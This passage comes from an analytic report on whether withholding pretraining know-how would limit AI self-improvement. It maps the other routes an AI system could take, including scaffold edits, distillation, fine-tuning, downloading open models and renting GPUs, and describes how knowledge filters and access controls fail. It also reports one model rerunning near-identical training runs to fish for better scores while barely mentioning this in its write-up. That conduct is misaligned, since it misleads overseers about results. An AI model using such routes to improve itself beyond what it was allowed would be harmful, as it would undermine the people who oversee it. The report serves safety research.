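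METR found shrinking returns in research on training itself, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each further 1% of speed costs people about $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The agents were good value for small sums but fell behind people as the budget grew. METR did not test the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

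Progress across the industry looks different, because companies can draw on better hardware, new data and new base models when one source of improvement runs out. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the trend down by company and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and then stayed at the new pace. One would expect a single lasting increase like this from a new technique such as large-scale reinforcement learning, whereas a feedback loop that was growing stronger would keep raising the pace.

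METR interprets Anthropic's acceleration differently. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years on certain tasks, and that about 80% of the speed-up could be due to greater use of AI in research. If so, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help. nostalgebraist objects that nobody explained OpenAI's very similar speed-up in 2024 this way, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Even if METR is right, the feedback happened at a company that could pretrain new models, so it is weak evidence of how far a system could get without pretraining.

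### When each generation needs a new training run

A better architecture or learning algorithm usually helps only after someone trains a model with it, often from scratch. A large training run takes months, so retraining could slow self-improvement. Tom Davidson modeled this effect for Forethought in 2025. Under his assumptions, progress took about 5 months to run away if new ideas took effect without retraining, and about 16 months if each generation had to be trained anew.

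Retraining delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, because gains in training efficiency can also shorten the training runs. Suppose researchers make training four times as efficient with each generation. They could use a factor of two to build a better model and the other to halve the length of the run. If the first run takes 4 months, the second takes 2 and the third takes 1, so any number of runs would take less than 8 months in total, not counting the research between them.

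Davidson's model starts after AI systems have automated AI research, so it doesn't estimate how soon that will happen or whether a system with only a scaffold and a fine-tuning library could bring it about. The 5-month case removes the delay of retraining but assumes that useful discoveries keep coming. It doesn't show that there is no limit to how much prompting, tools or fine-tuning can improve a model that somebody else pretrained.

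## What withholding pretraining craft would and would not block

An AI system that lacks pretraining craft can't train a successor from random weights. The other routes to improvement mostly require access rather than specialist knowledge: permission to edit a file, a copy of some weights, a few GPUs or a network connection.

| Route | Knowledge it needs | Access it needs | Does lack of pretraining craft stop it? |
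|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts, search and tools | Simple programming | A running model and a budget; a network for web search | No |
| A better scaffold | Programming, debugging, and tasks with reliable scores | Permission to change its own prompts or code | No |
| Self-made training data | How to check answers and prepare examples | Its own weights, or a service that trains them; GPUs | No |
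| Distillation | Which questions to ask, and how to fine-tune | A teacher, usually over a network; the student's weights; GPUs | No |
| Fine-tuning with a library or hosted service | How to choose examples and settings | Weights and GPUs, or a network and an account | Not for small models, and only partly for very large ones |
| Switching to a stronger open model | How to change a setting | A network or a copy of the weights; a cluster for the largest models | No |
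| Pretraining a successor | Pretraining craft | Trillions of tokens of text; a large cluster for weeks | Yes, unless the system finds or rediscovers the craft |

Withholding pretraining craft could hinder fine-tuning of very large models, because training them requires splitting the model across many GPUs, which is where SmolLM3's seed bug arose. A hosted service handles that splitting for the user.

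A system can also train small models from scratch without knowing how to run a large cluster. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC's grid puzzles. It solved about 76% of a public set of these puzzles, with two tries at each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one GPU. A larger system could use such a specialized model as a tool, but not as a replacement for itself.

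### A mathematician and a scientist

A model that knows only mathematics, can't program, and has no tool except a proof checker can't use any of the routes by itself. It reads a problem, writes a proof, and gets a verdict from the checker. Its operators could run it many times and train it on the proofs that pass, but then the operators are doing the improving. Knowing pretraining craft would make almost no difference, because the model would have no means of starting a training run even if it had memorized every published playbook.

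In this case, only the inability to program stops the model from improving itself, and that inability is harder to guarantee than it sounds. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is also a general programming language, so a model that writes formal proofs in it has already learned a good deal about writing code. A model can also delegate the programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on machine-learning research in this way. The model under test, called the Researcher, described experiments in words, and a separate agent, the Coder, wrote and ran the programs. Claude Opus 4.8 used GPU time about as efficiently in this arrangement as when it did both jobs itself.

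Opus 4.8 is a strong programmer, and its instructions reflect what a Coder can reasonably do. A model that had never learned to program might give much worse instructions. Still, anyone who connects a mathematics model to a coding agent should treat the pair as a system that can program.

On an isolated computer, a science model that can write and run code could add extra attempts to its own scaffold, rewrite its tools, and train small specialist models like Cognizant's. If it could also access its own weights and a GPU, it could fine-tune itself on its successful attempts. With a network connection, it could download a stronger model, query a teacher model, read about pretraining, and, if it had money, rent GPUs.

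Pretraining craft becomes the missing piece only when such a system also has a large cluster and a large body of text. That combination isn't far-fetched, because climate models and molecular simulations run on large clusters. But withholding the craft protects against a fairly specific situation. The mathematician is blocked without it, and the scientist can take most of the other routes regardless. (This comparison is the author's own.)

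### Whether the craft stays withheld

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject. The paper covers biology that could help someone make a weapon, so its results may not carry over unchanged to machine learning.

They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the data, they flagged training documents containing at least two terms from a list of telltale terms drawn from about 24,000 biology documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the dangerous biology, they scored no better than chance when they couldn't see a list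 of possible answers.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more.

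The filter failed a simpler test, in which the researchers wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, prevented the models from using the passages this way. But no defense the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

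Somebody can also supply a model with a training playbook. If developers filtered pretraining craft out of a model and then let it search the web, the model could probably use what it found. Training agents already rely on supplied know-how. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes giving a coding agent written guidance on things it might not know, such as where to store saved copies of a model. The agent then built a visual counting task and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. However, the agent already knew plenty about training, and it was doing reinforcement learning on an existing model rather than pretraining.

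Some features of pretraining craft make it harder to withhold than weapons biology:

- **It overlaps with useful subjects.** Terms such as "learning rate" and "gradient" appear throughout modern computational science. A filter that removed every document containing two of them would take out a lot that a science model needs.
- **Good examples are free.** O'Brien and colleagues think a shortage of high-quality text could hinder anyone who wants to teach the biology back, and note that their dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Playbooks, courses and training code are available to everyone.
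- **Some of it is only in code.** *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* points out that many recent tricks for faster pretraining had never appeared outside one public code repository. A filter designed for papers would miss them.

In another respect, the craft may be easier to protect. The biology questions were about single facts, and the researchers made them trivial for a nonexpert who had the passage. A month of pretraining takes hundreds of decisions, many about problems that no playbook describes, so a supplied document may help less.

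### Whether a system can invent what it has not read

Even if the filter keeps every document about the craft from the model, the system might still rediscover the craft by experiment, as people did. The tests below can't show whether it could, because they used models that had read a lot about machine learning. The tests measure how well a model can go beyond what it has read, which is a related skill.

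*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI. The researchers picked a recent human invention that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. They asked each model for a new post-training technique and gave it 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a human-invented method that uses feedback ignored by methods such as GRPO. For example, when a failed attempt produces an error message, the method turns that text into a detailed training signal without an outside teacher.

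Neither model found anything comparable. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier methods. At equal running times, the part of the technique that counted achieved 15% of the gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned it.

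Two newer models also fell short, though they had probably read about the human method during training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the paper's score even when given the original paper. So a model can fail to carry out the work even with the right document in its prompt, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that a written guide would be enough.

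AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points to the same conclusion, listing a lack of creativity and judgment among agents' current limitations in such research.

*TasteVal* seems to give the opposite answer. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight research problems, including choosing pretraining data, pretraining small language models and fine-tuning existing ones. Each Researcher had one GPU for up to 40 hours of computation. The comparison group was 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked through the same Coder. Only the best expert attempt on each problem counted. The measure is

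multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

for both to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

### Why the two results differ

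| | Epoch AI's test | *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a post-training method | Get the best score on eight set problems |
| Human standard | A published method that worked | The best of at least two expert attempts |
| GPU-hours | 3,000 | 40 |
| Internet | No | Yes |
| What the main figure measures | Size of the improvement | Speed in reaching a given score |
| Best result | 15% of the human gain | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

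The two studies probably reached different results mostly because they compared models with different human work. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none contained a structural part that was new to the literature. Neither did the experts' solutions, of which 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% altered a published part. *TasteVal* therefore compares models with people who were also recombining known ideas under a time limit. Epoch AI compared models with people who had found something new, and chose a case in which the new idea succeeded, a standard that most human research ideas would also fail to meet.

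The measures also track different kinds of progress, because a model can reach the expert's score in half the time but improve little after that. The efficiency of the best models in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

Clear feedback also helps. *TasteVal*'s scoring is quick and has little random variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts it was measured against had seen the score. Research on a new training method seldom has such good feedback, and in Epoch AI's test, chance variation was large enough to be mistaken for progress.

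The models in both tests were poor at knowing which results to believe, the part of pretraining craft that Hugging Face's team relied on most. The strongest experts in *TasteVal* began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Practice on small pretraining runs

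The NanoGPT speedrun offers more direct evidence because it is pretraining, though on a tiny scale. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, ran two agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The agents could change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. In two weeks, they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Both agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930.

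By August, the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with newer models and no internet access, starting from 3,290 steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models at choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method.

Agents can also get better at this through better organization or practice. Projects such as *AutoScientists* (2026) organize the search more cleverly. In that project, a team of agents reached a given loss on another small model in 34 five-minute experiments, while a single agent took 65. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the agent itself on the speedrun. The agent proposes changes in words, and a separate model writes the code. Its edits included two ordinary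 parts of pretraining craft, a faster GPU program and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

Most of these gains are shallow. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts them with Muon, an optimizer that people developed for the speedrun in 2024, which cut training time by 21% in one step. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the ideas from agents in METR's experiment usable, but thought many weren't very original. METR (2026) also warns that reports of AI contributions to such problems favor successes.

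The larger question is whether an agent could learn the craft of large training runs from small ones. Prime Intellect's agents spent about 1.4 GPU-hours on each run, so they could try almost anything. A typical trial run for SmolLM3 took about 288 GPU-hours, and ten thousand such runs would have used roughly ten times as many GPU-hours as the model's main pretraining run. At that scale, an agent has to choose its experiments well, and *TasteVal* suggests that the best models are becoming good at this.

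Some problems never appear in a small run. Training a model on one GPU can't expose errors in how a model is split across several, and a three-minute run doesn't overfill a cluster's storage. A system could learn about these problems only by reading about them or by making the mistakes on a cluster.

Agents at OpenAI do have that opportunity. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) summarizes the company's own figures from November. Working without help, the agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea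 began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These agents work beside experts on an established system, so their results show how a model might pick up the craft on the job but don't show that it could do so alone.

### The base model as a ceiling

One view is that withholding pretraining craft would work, because the base model limits everything built on top of it. Jain and colleagues stated this premise most clearly in 2023, in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of *Deep Ignorance*. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around them. Yue and colleagues concluded much the same about reinforcement learning.

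Neither group discusses withholding pretraining craft, so the following argument is this report's own. If the other routes mostly bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining, their gains should shrink as fewer of those abilities remain to bring out. A system limited to these routes would improve for a while and then level off. To go further, it would need a better base model, which it couldn't make. The speedrun results fit this view, since the agents mostly refined known methods.

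The argument is strongest for a sealed system whose developers have already trained it thoroughly. It is weaker for one with a good base model and little post-training, because more post-training may improve it a great deal. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose base models were almost equally good, shows how much a leading company can gain this way.

If fine-tuning can't add much to a model's capabilities or remove much from them, developers who want to withhold pretraining craft would have to filter it out of the data before pretraining. That means paying to train a new base model instead of editing an existing one.

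### Borrowed models and public knowledge

Others expect AI systems to improve a great deal without ever pretraining a model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that within two years AI models will be able to choose an objective, find an open-weight model and improve it by themselves. He was writing about agents' rapid progress on *PostTrainBench*.

*Athanor* (2026) suggests that part of this has already happened. Its agents carried out a complete post-training project from public data for about $12,000 in GPU time and model use. The paper predicts that anyone with enough computing power and an automatic way to score the behavior they want will be able to do the same. The main limit it found was that the agents' ideas were too similar.

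Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives a reason to think that a model could also learn the withheld craft. The essay assumes, without proving, that AI research consists largely of optimizing complicated software and running experiments, and that much of this work reduces to software engineering. If so, a model that programs well already has most of what it needs.

The speedrun's history offers some support for this. METR (2026) sorted the ideas behind a 31-fold speed-up by where they came from. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the progress came from borrowing and only about a seventh from invention. An agent that could read and adapt but never invent could still have contributed a lot. However, people used judgment to choose which ideas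 to borrow.

This view has less to say about growth beyond the frontier. A system that borrows models can catch up with what others have released, and then has to wait. How serious that is depends on the danger in question. Someone worried about a science model that becomes a capable hacker should care about how quickly it could catch up. Someone worried about a system that leaves all others behind should care more about whether it could pretrain. (This distinction is the author's own.)

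### Limits on access

A third group of writers doubts that knowledge is the main constraint. AI as Normal Technology's article says that limited computing power and data from real-world experiments could slow AI progress even if agents overcame their lack of judgment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI also thinks computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

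Both are forecasts about the pace of research. Neither proposes to make a system safe by restricting its access, so that argument is also the author's own. Every route in the table needs some form of access, while only one needs pretraining craft. The craft is of little use without a cluster. SmolLM3's main run would have taken more than 31 years on a single GPU, however expert the person or program in charge. Access is also easier to check than knowledge. An operator can count GPU-hours and see whether a network cable is plugged in, but can't easily tell whether a model has worked out a fact for itself. An operator can also withdraw access after a mistake, but can't take back a published document.

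*Deep Ignorance* describes a way to combine the two kinds of limit. A company could filter sensitive knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. If the company did this with pretraining craft, an approved engineer would get full help, while a science model running unattended would get none. The company would also have to control the model's other sources, since a model with open web access could look up the same knowledge there.

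Access limits are hard to apply because some routes to self-improvement need little computing power. The s1 project trained a good reasoning model in about 7 GPU-hours, and a gaming computer can fine-tune a small model. A science model needs papers to read and computing power for its simulations, so its operators can't simply take both away. They could give it a fixed copy of the literature instead of a live connection, keep its weights on a machine it can't reach, and accept only approved simulation programs on the cluster. Those measures would make distillation, fine-tuning and pretraining much harder, but they wouldn't stop the model from rewriting its own prompts and tools. To prevent that, the operators would have to stop it from saving changes to its scaffold, but the model would also need those saved changes to remember what it learned from earlier experiments.
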